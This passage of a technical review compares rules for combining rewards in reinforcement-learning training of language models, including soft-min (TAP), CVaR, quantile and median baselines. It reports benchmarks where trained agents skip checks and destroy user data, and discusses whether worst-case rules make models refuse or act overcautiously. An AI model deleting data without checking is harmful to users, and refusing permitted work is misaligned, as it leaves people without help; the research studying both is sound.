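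Qu and colleagues also found interference in the opposite direction. When they mixed easy problems into ordinary training, performance on hard problems levelled off lower than when they trained on hard problems alone. Shared parameters can therefore reduce performance on hard prompts under the mean and on easy prompts under pass@k.

Pass@k makes most sense when people will use several attempts and a reliable checker can pick out a good one, as with code that has thorough tests. If the checker is unreliable, choosing the highest reward also favours grading mistakes. When people will mostly use a single response, the evidence favours a moderate soft-max tilt, or a high $k$ early in training followed by a return to the mean.

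Failed attempts also have to be harmless. Direct scores almost 1 under max@4, but if the user runs all four attempts on the live database, there is a 34% chance that at least one destroys data.

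## Rules that favour the worst responses: the soft-min and CVaR

When an agent works directly on someone's files, each command takes effect immediately, so nobody can pick the best of ten attempts. Because one bad deletion can outweigh a hundred good ones, developers of such agents may want a rule that gives extra weight to the worst responses.

Dong and colleagues designed TAP (Tail-Aware Post-training), the soft-min method mentioned earlier, for this purpose. They study harm from ordinary requests rather than malicious ones. The harm comes from some fact about the user's system that isn't in the request. The agent could discover this fact by checking first, but checking adds a little work every time.

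### Ordinary requests with a hidden hazard

Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 tasks from 64 business domains. In one task, a user asks an agent to remove three old pricing tables that a newer system has replaced. The agent can delete all three with one command and close the ticket. But in 10% of episodes, a nightly job still uses the tables, which hold the only copies of 1,126 prices that staff entered after the switch. An agent that checked would discover this and could copy the prices before deleting anything.

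The shortcut takes two tool calls in nearly every task, while the careful path takes a median of seven even when there is no hazard. On average, 12.4% of episodes contain a hazard. The reward adds points for finished work and subtracts a penalty for each call and each check. A catastrophe replaces this total with a negative reward, typically −0.70.

Dong and colleagues kept a task only if acting directly had an expected reward 0.03 to 0.30 higher than the best safe path, and the safe path did much better in its worst 25% of outcomes. Every task therefore has a built-in conflict between the mean and the worst case, and a model that learns to skip the check when trained on the mean is learning the behaviour that earns more reward. SafeTask can be used to measure how much the combining rule matters when there is such a conflict, but not how often developers' own rewards contain one.

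They also adapted CAPE-Bench, a set of paired tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file, which determines whether the requested action is a violation.

### How much is a check worth?

Suppose acting directly earns $r_0$ but loses $\Delta$ with probability $p$, while checking first always earns $r_0-\delta$. The cost $\delta$ works like an insurance premium. Under the mean, the premium is worth paying if $\delta<p\Delta$. Under the soft-min rule with $\beta=-\kappa$, it is worth paying if

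$$\delta<\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{\kappa\Delta}\right)$$

With $p=0.1$, $\Delta=1.5$ and $\kappa=2$, the limit is 0.15 under the mean and 0.53 under the soft-min rule, so a check with a reward penalty of 0.3 is worthwhile only under the soft-min rule. When the request is always harmful ($p=1$), both limits equal $\Delta$ and the rules agree, so training models to refuse plainly harmful requests doesn't expose the problem.

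Dong and colleagues argue that the soft-min score represents what a risk-averse user would choose. One could reply that if users mind disasters that much, the penalty for a disaster is too small. In this example, the mean also favours checking once the loss $\Delta$ exceeds 3. For a single known hazard, a larger penalty and a soft-min rule can lead to the same choice.

### Why the tilt fades, and what it costs to fix it

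The soft-min rule gives each response in a group a weight $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$, where $\beta$ is negative and the weights sum to 1. If two rewards differ by $d$ standard deviations, the worse response gets $e^{|\beta|\sigma d}$ times the weight of the better one, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As training makes responses more alike, $\sigma$ shrinks, the weights become nearly equal, and the update approaches the one for the mean. TAP avoids this by standardising the rewards in each group before computing the weights. The advantage is then $1-Gw_i$, where $G$ is the group size, and TAP uses $\beta=-2$ for every model and task.

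With the rewards from the example above, a group of eight responses might include five that act directly and succeed, two that check first and one that causes a disaster.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly and succeeds (5) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Checks first (2) | 0.7 | −0.08 | 0.94 |
| Acts directly and causes harm (1) | −0.5 | −2.55 | −6.81 |

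Under GRPO, acting directly gets 0.03 when averaged over its good and bad outcomes, and checking gets −0.08, so training encourages acting directly. The tilt in TAP reverses this, giving acting directly −0.31 and checking 0.94.

Standardising has two drawbacks. First, the effective tilt on the original rewards is $\beta/\sigma$, which doubles when the spread halves. TAP therefore no longer maximises the certainty equivalent of a user with a fixed attitude to risk.

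Second, in a group with no disaster, the responses that check first are the worst ones, and TAP gives them a large negative advantage. Suppose only one response in a group of 32 checks first. About 4% of groups contain no disaster, and in those the check gets an advantage of −31. In the other groups it gets slightly less than 1. The average is −0.26, so training discourages checking even though the soft-min rule favours it. Applying the same tilt to the original rewards would give the lone check a positive average advantage. With three checks per group, their average advantage under TAP is about 0.5, so checking can become more common.

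TAP therefore works in this example only if the policy already checks fairly often. To ensure this in the CAPE-Bench experiments, Dong and colleagues kept only task templates for which the untrained model took the careful path in at least 5% of safe episodes. They also fine-tuned two of the three models beforehand on successful episodes, 38% of which included a check or a request for permission.

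### Less harm, but still a lot

They trained three open models with groups of 32. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of risky episodes that ended in harm, then the percentage of safe episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Benchmark and model | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 / 96.7 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 66.5 / 99.0 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 / 88.2 | 99.3 / 98.9 | 81.6 / 94.1 |
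| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 / 95.9 | 99.0 / 99.5 | 56.9 / 94.8 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 / 64.8 | 86.3 / 85.9 | 0.0 / 94.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 / 66.3 | 86.1 / 84.6 | 27.9 / 74.6 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 / 85.0 | 98.6 / 98.7 | 25.4 / 96.1 |

GRPO made every model more dangerous than it was before training, while TAP made every model safer. But after TAP, all three models still caused harm in most of SafeTask's risky episodes, and OLMo's harm rate there fell by only 3.2 points. Telling the untrained OLMo to be careful lowered the rate slightly more, to 80.0%, though it completed fewer tasks. The SafeTask result for Qwen3-8B with TAP is an average of three training runs, but every other trained result comes from a single run.

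Standardising mattered for some models. Without it, the soft-min method left harm on SafeTask at 99.6% for Gemma, 90.8% for OLMo and 71.9% for Qwen3-8B.

Dong and colleagues also tested the harsher penalty by keeping GRPO and multiplying every negative reward by eight. Harm was still 94.3% for Qwen3-8B, 94.8% for OLMo and 95.9% for Gemma. GRPO's division cancels most of the increase because it limits the advantage of an outlier. Groups without a disaster don't change, so training on them still discourages the check.

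This result is evidence against larger penalties in GRPO, but not against using the mean. In a task with SafeTask's median hazard rate of 8% and median penalty of 0.70, making the penalty eight times larger lowers the expected reward of acting directly by about 0.39. That exceeds the largest advantage acting directly could have had, so checking would now have the higher mean reward. Dong and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative to TAP, which is the larger penalty without the division.

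### Setting a limit on the harm rate

Developers can set a limit on how often violations occur, say in 1% of responses, instead of choosing a penalty. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adjust the penalty automatically. Its multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it.

GRPO's division interferes with this too. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the result, raising one multiplier also changes the divisor, which alters the weight on the reward and on every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each type of violation separately, then combine them using the multipliers. They report that this keeps policies closer to the limits in a small grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task,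 with task performance at least as good.

Constrained GRPO did much worse in the TAP experiments, leaving harm between 96.8% and 99.1% on SafeTask and between 67.6% and 91.4% on CAPE-Bench. This is surprising, since any limit well below the hazard rate should rule out always taking the shortcut. Perhaps the multiplier had too little time to grow, as training lasted only 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for clinical agents, also uses constrained GRPO and warns that it doesn't guarantee a policy will meet the safety limit.

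Even when the limit holds, it does not control the worst case. Every violation counts the same, so losing one file counts as much as losing the whole database unless developers set separate limits. The limit also applies to the average over prompts, so the rate of harm can still be high on a few of them.

### Does a worst-case rule teach models to refuse?

A model that refuses every request never destroys any data. If refusing earns 0, the model scores higher than Direct under both CVaR at 20% and the soft-min rule with $\beta=-1$, since both rules give Direct a negative score. Training with a worst-case rule could therefore produce a model that is safe because it refuses every request.

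Dong and colleagues reply that refusing also earns a low reward, so it falls into the same tail as harm and training penalises it just as strongly. This overstates the penalty on refusing, because doing nothing on SafeTask earns about 0 while a catastrophe typically earns −0.70, so an exponential tilt still puts much more weight on the catastrophe. Having a better option keeps the model from learning to refuse. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if its best safe path earned at least 0.40 on average and a positive reward in every outcome. In the database example, Careful is the better option, with a guaranteed 0.4.

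The evidence supports them where such a path exists. TAP's completion rates were higher than GRPO's or within about five points of them, except for OLMo on CAPE-Bench, where TAP's was ten points lower. On the retail tasks of $\tau$-bench, a test of customer-service agents, TAP cut Qwen3-8B's harm from 51.2% to 3.1% and raised completion from 16.3% to 20.0%. Gemma even became less cautious in one respect. After TAP, it was worse at recognising that none of the available tools suited a request, with accuracy on one test falling from 50.8% to 37.5%. These experiments don't cover requests where every useful response carries some risk, which is where the objection is strongest.

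A model can also be too cautious without refusing. Dong and colleagues trained a simple policy to choose between American stocks, Treasury bills and cash, using annual returns from 1927 to 2025. GRPO learned to choose stocks. TAP chose Treasury bills 99.8% of the time, which cut the expected return from 12.2% to 3.3%. It avoided cash, the equivalent of refusing, but many long-term savers would consider the bills too cautious. The right tilt depends on the user and the stakes, but TAP uses the same one for everybody.

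### Training on the worst few responses

CVaR makes the degree of caution easier to interpret, because $\alpha$ is the fraction of responses that counts.

1. Sample responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold $q$, the highest reward among the worst fraction $\alpha$.
3. Give each response below the threshold the advantage $(r-q)/\alpha$, and every other response 0.
4. Update the policy, then sample again and find a new threshold.

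Very few responses affect each update. In a group of eight with $\alpha=0.2$, rounding up leaves two responses in the tail, and the better of these sets the threshold, so only the worst response has a non-zero advantage. If a group from Direct contains one disaster, the disaster gets $(-4-1)/0.2=-25$ and the other seven responses get zero. 43% of groups from Direct contain no disaster, and in those every response gets zero. Updates are therefore either large or absent, and steady learning requires many more samples than training on the mean.

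A second difficulty is that early in training the worst responses may all be failures, so the policy learns what to avoid but gets little guidance towards anything better. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by starting from a model already fine-tuned on good examples. The method uses all responses for the first updates, then gradually narrows the batch to the worst fraction $\alpha$.

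They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and, in two other tasks, to continue texts without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score rose from −1.16 with ordinary RLHF to −0.44. Toxicity scores on the hardest prompts improved in both of the other tasks. But their tail consists of the worst responses across a batch of *different* prompts, so most of it comes from nasty prompts. A rare bad response to a harmless prompt gets extra weight only if it is among the worst in the whole batch.

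The effect on average reward is hard to determine. The average return during training, which includes the KL penalty, fell below that of ordinary RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of high-return responses in each batch. But the graders' own average reward rose. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts sample text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews, indicating a slight loss of fluency. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the average reward and the perplexity.

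Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the tail separately for each prompt. They use an equivalent definition of CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_\eta\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,0)\big]\right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold $q$. A small network learns to predict it from the prompt and $\alpha$. Training raises the prediction when less than a fraction $\alpha$ of responses score below it and lowers it when more do. The policy also receives $\alpha$ as an input, so one model can act more or less cautiously without retraining. For a 70-million-parameter model, this increased the parameter count by about 1%.

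They compared this adjustable model with separate models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at a fixed $\alpha$. The table shows the average reward over the worst 20% of responses and over the worst 80%, which is closer to an ordinary average.

| Model | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
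| Trained at $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

On film reviews, training for the extreme tail lowered the near-average score by 0.10, but this drop is uncertain because scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. On the safety task, the same approach improved both scores, and the gain in the tail score was much larger than that variation. Making a model more cautious may therefore do little to reduce its near-average score when most of its responses have room to improve in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted method for choosing $\alpha$.

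### RiskPO: the worst bundles of questions

A rule that favours the worst responses to a prompt does not favour the hardest prompts. With a pass-or-fail check and $\beta=-2$, the soft-min rule gives a prompt that the policy passes 90% of the time about four times the weight of one it passes 10% of the time. By contrast, *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower-tail objective to make a model learn from questions it usually gets wrong.

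Responses to a single mathematics question score only 0 or 1, so quantiles can separate them only coarsely. RiskPO therefore combines questions into bundles. It samples several responses to each of five questions, then forms bundles that contain one response to each question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers. The objective gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores, ordinary weight to the middle 60%, and none to the top 20%. All five responses in a bundle share the same advantage.

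This is a different unit of aggregation from the one in the rest of this section. A response's advantage now depends on how the policy did on four unrelated questions. It also undermines the claim that RiskPO emphasises hard questions. Let $S$ be the number of correct answers to the other four questions, and let $A(s)$ be the advantage of a bundle with score $s$. The average update for question $x$ is

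$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(S+1)-A(S)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\, p(x)$$

If the questions in a bundle are drawn at random from the training set, $S$ has the same distribution for every question $x$. Every question then gets the same average weight, as it would under the mean. A question gets extra weight when the other questions in its bundle go badly, but this raises the weight of easy questions as much as hard ones. The calculation treats the thresholds as fixed and ignores clipping.

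The reported gains may still be real, but they need another explanation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO. Some of the largest gains were on the AIME competition sets, but its 6.7-point lead over DAPO on AIME 2024 amounts to two problems out of 30. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five and 65.8% without bundles, which was slightly below GRPO. Ren and colleagues also found that RiskPO kept the policy's choices more varied during training. RiskPO also drops GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, which could account for part of the difference.

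### Succeeding every time

For an agent that runs the same job every night, even a 90% success rate may not be enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, often written pass^k, is $p^k$. An agent with a 90% success rate therefore has a 43% chance of getting through eight nights without a failure, and one with a 95% success rate has a 66% chance.

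With pass-or-fail rewards, this is the min@k rule, which gives most of its training signal on prompts that the policy already handles well. Under the leave-one-out advantage described earlier, removing one of $k$ responses changes the minimum only if that response is the single failure. It then gets an advantage of −1, and all the others get 0. For $k=4$, exactly one response fails in 29% of groups when the pass rate $p$ is 0.9, but in only 0.4% when $p=0.1$. A model would therefore need to learn hard tasks under another rule first.

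Agent evaluations commonly use pass^k, but training directly on it seems rare. As with pass@k, a separate objective matters mainly when prompts compete for the same parameters. The closest evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who ran each SafeTask request 16 times with hazards appearing at their usual rates. For Qwen3-8B, the chance of at least one harmful run was 81.2% before training, 87.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after TAP.

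## Medians and quantiles: what robustness to outliers keeps and discards

Rules that give the most weight to the worst responses depend on the grader scoring those responses correctly. If a test program crashes and gives a correct answer a reward of −4, CVaR and the soft-min rule push that answer down as hard as a truly disastrous one. The standard statistical remedy for a few extreme values is to replace the mean with the median or another quantile. Several teams have tried this in preference training, and its effect on the policy depends heavily on where in the calculation the quantile is used.

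### Breakdown point and bounded influence

Robust statistics, much of which Peter Huber and Frank Hampel developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has two measures of how outliers affect a rule for combining rewards. A rule has *bounded influence* if its influence function, which gives each response its advantage, stays within fixed limits however extreme the reward. Its *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the rewards that, if corrupted, could move the score arbitrarily far.

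One corrupted reward can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is zero. A trimmed mean that drops a fraction $\gamma$ at each end stays bounded until the corrupted share exceeds $\gamma$. Corrupted rewards can push the $\tau$-quantile down without limit only if they fill every rank up to $\tau$, and up without limit only if they fill every rank above $\tau$. The quantile's breakdown point is therefore the smaller of $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, which peaks at 50% for the median.

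The last two columns show how each rule scores Direct, which earns 1 in 90% of responses and destroys data in the other 10%.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Disaster earns −4 | Disaster earns −4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | −399.1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | −1.5 | −1,999.5 |
| 5% quantile | 5% | −4 | −4,000 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% quantile | 20% | 1 | 1 |
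| Median | 50% | 1 | 1 |

CVaR breaks down this easily only when the false rewards are low. False high rewards can raise it without limit only if they make up more than 80% of the responses.

When rewards are smoothly spread, the influence function of a trimmed mean is flat beyond the trimming points, at its lowest value on one side and its highest on the other. The correct update therefore pushes the worst response down as hard as any other, but ignores how much worse it is. It is easy to implement this wrongly by deleting the extreme responses from the group, which gives them an advantage of zero.

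### Contamination or evidence?

In classical robust statistics, a rare extreme value is usually an error that should have little effect on the estimate, but for a developer worried about safety, the response that produced it may be the most informative in the group.

Any quantile above the 10% level gives Direct a score of 1, whether a disaster loses the user an afternoon or the whole company. This follows directly from the robustness. Suppose another policy always gives perfect answers, but the grader mistakes 10% of them for disasters. Its rewards are then 1 nine times in ten and −4 otherwise, the same as Direct's. An aggregation rule depends only on the rewards, so it must give both policies the same score, and a rule that ignores the grader's mistakes also ignores real disasters.

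Choosing a lower quantile doesn't solve this problem. The 5% quantile reflects Direct's disasters, but false alarms on 5% of responses are then enough to ruin a good policy's score. The score also stays the same however often disasters happen beyond 5%, so Direct would score −4 whether it destroyed data 6% or 60% of the time. Distinguishing a grading error from a disaster requires information besides the reward, such as a second grader or an estimate of the first one's reliability.

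### Training on a true quantile

Let $F(r)$ be the chance that a response earns $r$ or less, $f$ the density of rewards, and $q$ the $\tau$-quantile. Since $F(q)=\tau$ by definition, differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, q=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F(r)}{f(r)}\bigg|_{r=q}$$

*Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Jiang, Hu and Peng, 2023) explains why the gradient of a quantile is hard to estimate. Its formula contains the quantile itself, which is unknown and moves as the policy changes. It also contains the density of rewards at the quantile, which usually has no formula. One sampled response gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the mean, but there is no comparable estimate for a quantile.

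Their algorithm, QPO, avoids the density by noting that it is never negative, so leaving it out changes the length of the step and not its direction. It then keeps a running estimate of $q$ alongside the policy. After each sampled reward $R$,

1. it updates the estimate to $q+\rho\,(\tau-\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\})$, where $\rho$ is a step size and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise
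2. it updates the policy with $-\mathbf{1}\{R\le q\}$ in place of the reward.

For $\tau=0.1$, the quantile estimate rises by $0.1\rho$ after a reward above it and falls by $0.9\rho$ otherwise, so it settles where a tenth of rewards lie at or below it. The estimate has to adjust faster than the policy to stay close to the current quantile. In simulated investment and inventory problems, QPO and a variant that reuses samples did better on the quantile than existing algorithms.

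In language model training, every prompt has its own quantile and may come up only a few times, so keeping a running estimate for each one isn't practical. A network that predicts the threshold from the prompt, like the one Liu and colleagues use for CVaR, could replace these estimates. Leaving out the density is also no longer harmless, because it multiplies each prompt's gradient by that prompt's own density. A prompt whose rewards cluster tightly around the quantile then gets far more weight than one whose rewards are spread out, and the update no longer raises the average quantile over prompts.

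With a pass-or-fail check, the exact quantile is nearly useless as a training objective. The $\tau$-quantile is 0 when the success probability $p$ is at most $1-\tau$ and 1 when $p$ is higher, so training on the median would give no signal at $p=0.3$ or $p=0.7$. The expected median of a small group of responses increases smoothly with $p$ instead. For three responses it equals $3p^2-2p^3$, which is also the probability that a majority vote among them is correct when there are only two possible answers.

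The jump causes problems even with many reward levels. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026) study an algorithm that maximises a quantile while learning how its environment behaves. They prove that its total shortfall must grow in some environments as the target level approaches a jump. Direct's rewards jump at the 10% level, so a target of 11% is much harder to learn than one of 15%, because the algorithm has to distinguish a disaster rate of 10% from one of 11%. When rewards add up over many steps, even calculating the exact quantile of a fixed policy is PP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in a class that includes NP).

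They smooth the objective by averaging the quantiles just below the target. For Direct, a target of 15% with a buffer of 10 percentage points averages the rewards at ranks from 5% to 15%. Half of these are disasters, so the score is −1.5. If the disaster rate fell to 7%, the score would rise to 0, but the exact 15% quantile would stay at 1. If the buffer extends to the lowest rank, the result is CVaR.

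Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues use the buffer temporarily, shrinking it as the algorithm learns. A permanent buffer would be a reasonable compromise. It would ignore the worst 5% of rewards as possible grading errors and still respond to the frequency and severity of disasters outside that 5%. But we would have to know that grading errors affect less than 5% of responses, and the buffer would also ignore disasters rarer than that.

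### Quantile Advantage Estimation

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (QAE; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary reward but uses a group quantile, usually at $\tau=0.4$, instead of the group mean as the baseline. It still divides by the group's standard deviation.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the baseline is 0 if at most a fraction $1-\tau$ of the group passes and 1 otherwise. Passes get a positive advantage on hard prompts, where the baseline is 0, and fails get a negative advantage on easy prompts, where it is 1. All other responses get zero advantage. For groups of eight and $\tau=0.4$, the baseline switches from 0 to 1 between four and five passes.

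| Passes in the group | GRPO: pass, fail | QAE: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 3.02, 0 |
| 4 | 1.00, −1.00 | 2.00, 0 |
| 5 | 0.77, −1.29 | 0, −2.07 |
| 7 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0, −3.02 |

Rewards of 0 and 1 have no outliers, so the robustness to outliers that Wu and colleagues attribute to the quantile doesn't help here. The quantile is also less stable than the group mean in this case, since a fifth pass moves the quantile baseline from 0 to 1 but moves the mean by only an eighth.

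In every row, the gap between a pass and a fail is the same under both methods. The prompt weight depends on this gap, so with very large groups QAE and GRPO have the same expected update, except right at the threshold. Small groups add a correction, because each response helps determine its own baseline. If exactly four of the other seven responses pass, a response has zero advantage whether it passes or fails. This reduces the weight most for prompts of medium difficulty. With groups of eight, the prompt weight at $p=0.5$ is 1.52 under QAE and 1.86 under GRPO, while at $p=0.05$ it is 2.80 under QAE and 2.47 under GRPO. These differences change what training rewards only modestly, and they have little to do with robustness.

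The measured gains are sometimes large. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and sampled 32 answers to each test question. Replacing the mean with the quantile raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%, or two to three of its 30 problems, and on AIME 2025 from 32.7% to 34.9%. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 hardly changed, at 71.2% and 71.6%. Adding QAE to two other methods for controlling entropy raised accuracy by about four points on each AIME test with one method and almost nothing with the other. About 80% of responses got zero advantage.

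The QAE paper attributes the gains to steadier entropy. Under DAPO, entropy rose sharply early in training, mostly through responses with negative advantages, and accuracy later stalled. QAE held entropy steady, but a quantile level of 0.8 made it climb again, and a level of 0.2 left the policy with too little variety to improve much.

They also give a proof that, among baselines between 0 and 1, the quantile raises entropy least on hard prompts and most on easy ones. In the proof, an update changes each response's logit by its probability times its advantage. However, the exact policy gradient first subtracts the average advantage from each response's advantage, which cancels any fixed baseline. To first order, the expected change in entropy is therefore the same for all these baselines.

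The baseline does matter in individual sampled steps. Like PKPO, QAE reinforces only the sampled successes on hard prompts, and it penalizes only the sampled failures on easy ones. Clipping adds another difference because it limits increases and decreases in a token's probability separately, and QAE's updates for a given prompt all push in one direction.

An ablation supports this explanation. When clipping allowed probabilities to rise by up to 28%, ignoring failed responses on hard prompts gave nearly all of QAE's benefit. When the limit was 20%, ignoring correct responses on easy prompts mattered more. If QAE worked by improving the objective, there would be little reason for the clipping range to change which of the two mattered more.

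### A median for very small groups

With only two or four responses per prompt, one high reward can shift the group mean a long way. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, measured how often this gives a response an advantage of the wrong sign, using 128 responses per prompt to determine the correct sign. The median produced fewer of these sign flips than the mean, especially in the smallest groups.

MC-GRPO samples one extra response so that the group has an odd number. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's median reward and dividing by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. The middle response gets an advantage of zero, so training leaves it out. The table shows accuracy on school word problems for Qwen3-1.7B. In the control, Kim also sampled an extra response but subtracted the mean, then dropped the response with the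 smallest advantage.

| Responses used per prompt | GRPO | Control | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The extra sample alone doesn't explain the gain, although Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether the smallest version of MC-GRPO drew three responses or four. On harder mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with two responses and from 75.8% to 77.0% with eight.

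Kim's explanation relies on a further experiment, in which reversing the sign of 5% of advantages at random reduced accuracy by about 4 points. But a random reversal can give the worse response the higher advantage, whereas a noisy baseline shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount, so the better response still gets the higher one.

Dividing by the median absolute deviation causes another problem. In a group with an odd number of responses and pass-or-fail rewards, more than half of the responses share the median reward, so the deviation is always zero. The divisor is then the small constant that prevents division by zero, and the responses in the minority get enormous advantages. The majority get zero advantage, as under QAE with $\tau=0.5$. Groups with a non-zero deviation, which some partial-credit rewards produce, contribute very little by comparison. Some of MC-GRPO's effect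 may therefore come from this unintended weighting.

In groups this small, the median also changes the objective, because MC-GRPO computes it from the whole group. With three responses, training raises the mean reward minus a third of the expected median. Ignoring the division, Long shot scores 0.272, Careful 0.267 and Direct 0.213. Direct therefore ranks last when the median is the baseline in groups of three, although it ranks first when the median is the objective. With nine responses, the subtracted term is small enough that Direct scores highest again.

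Kim tested the method only on automatically checked math problems, and notes that it may behave differently with noisier learned rewards, where robustness would be most useful.

### Capping the outlier itself

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) also tested learned rewards in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*. They prove that a robust baseline alone can't limit an outlier's advantage without erasing the differences between the other responses. The outlier's advantage grows without limit if the divisor stays small, and a divisor that grows enough to prevent this shrinks the other advantages to zero.

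Their method, RoVR-GSPO, therefore subtracts a robust centre and then passes each difference $u$ through a function that levels off at a cap $c$:

$$\chi(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/c)^2}}$$

The transformation leaves small differences almost unchanged and limits the size of every difference to at most $c$. The method then divides by the typical size of the transformed differences.

To check the mechanism, Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses with learned rewards and shifted one reward in each group by more than 100 times the typical spread within a group. Ordinary normalisation preserved 3.6% of the original contrast between the other responses. The robust centre alone preserved 3.5%, and adding the cap raised this to 52%.

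An earlier example shows the drawback, with four responses that earn 1, three that earn 0 and one that is a disaster. Here $c=1$, as in the main experiments, and the centre is computed from all eight responses together.

| Disaster reward | Method | Advantage of a 1 | Advantage of a 0 | Advantage of the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | GRPO | 0.63 | 0.00 | −2.53 |
| −4 | RoVR | 0.94 | −0.67 | −1.77 |
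| −4,000 | GRPO | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| −4,000 | RoVR | 0.94 | −0.65 | −1.80 |

Under RoVR, the policy can still learn to fix the problem instead of doing nothing, even when the group contains a reward of −4,000. But a disaster now counts less than three times as much as a harmless failure.

The cap changes what training rewards because it replaces the reward with a compressed version. Li and colleagues prove that a baseline and a divisor computed without a response's own reward change only the weight of the whole prompt, but the cap has no such guarantee. If we fix the centre at 0.4, Careful's reward, and leave out the division, Careful averages 0 and Direct averages 0.37, or 0.36 if disasters earn −4,000. Direct stays ahead however bad its disasters are, whereas under the plain mean, Careful leads once disasters earn less than −5.

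The cap is easier to defend than a median, though, because it is adjustable. With $c=100$, a disaster at −4,000 counts as about −100 and Careful comes out ahead again. Developers could set $c$ near the worst reward a real response could deserve, so that anything beyond it is probably an error. A high cap would preserve less of the contrast between ordinary responses.

In training, the full method had higher average accuracy than GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and reward, with three runs each. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average gain was 2.1 points with an automatic check and 4.0 with a learned reward. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it was 1.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. The gains were larger with the learned reward, which is noisier, as one would expect if robustness were helping.

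However, the treatment of rewards accounted for less than half of the improvement. The method also makes GSPO's averaging of probability changes over tokens less sensitive to a few unusual tokens. In the test with Qwen3-4B-Base and the learned reward, the robust advantages alone gained 1.0 point, the token change alone gained 2.2, and the two together gained 4.0. The robust advantages alone left one of the five benchmarks unchanged and slightly lowered another.

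### Resisting bad labels without ignoring disasters

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep CVaR as the objective and make the reward-learning step robust. A person compares each new attempt with a fixed reference attempt, and an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of the answers over $N$ rounds. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the algorithm learns the weights from these comparisons.

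CVaR makes such errors more harmful. At $\alpha=0.2$, an error concentrated on the worst outcomes can do five times the damage it would under the mean.

Ni and Lai limit the damage from false answers by giving less weight to comparisons whose features are unlike those of earlier ones, because a false answer has the most effect where there is little other evidence. The algorithm sets each weight before it receives the answer, so a comparison never loses weight because its answer was unfavourable. Under a median or a cap, by contrast, a reward loses weight because it is extreme.

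The total shortfall from the best possible CVaR provably grows roughly as $\sqrt{N/\alpha}+C/\alpha$, leaving out factors for the number of features and the comparison model. The first term comes from ordinary learning and the second from corrupted labels. Lowering $\alpha$ from the worst 20% of outcomes to the worst 5% doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so clean labels matter more when a developer cares more about rare disasters.

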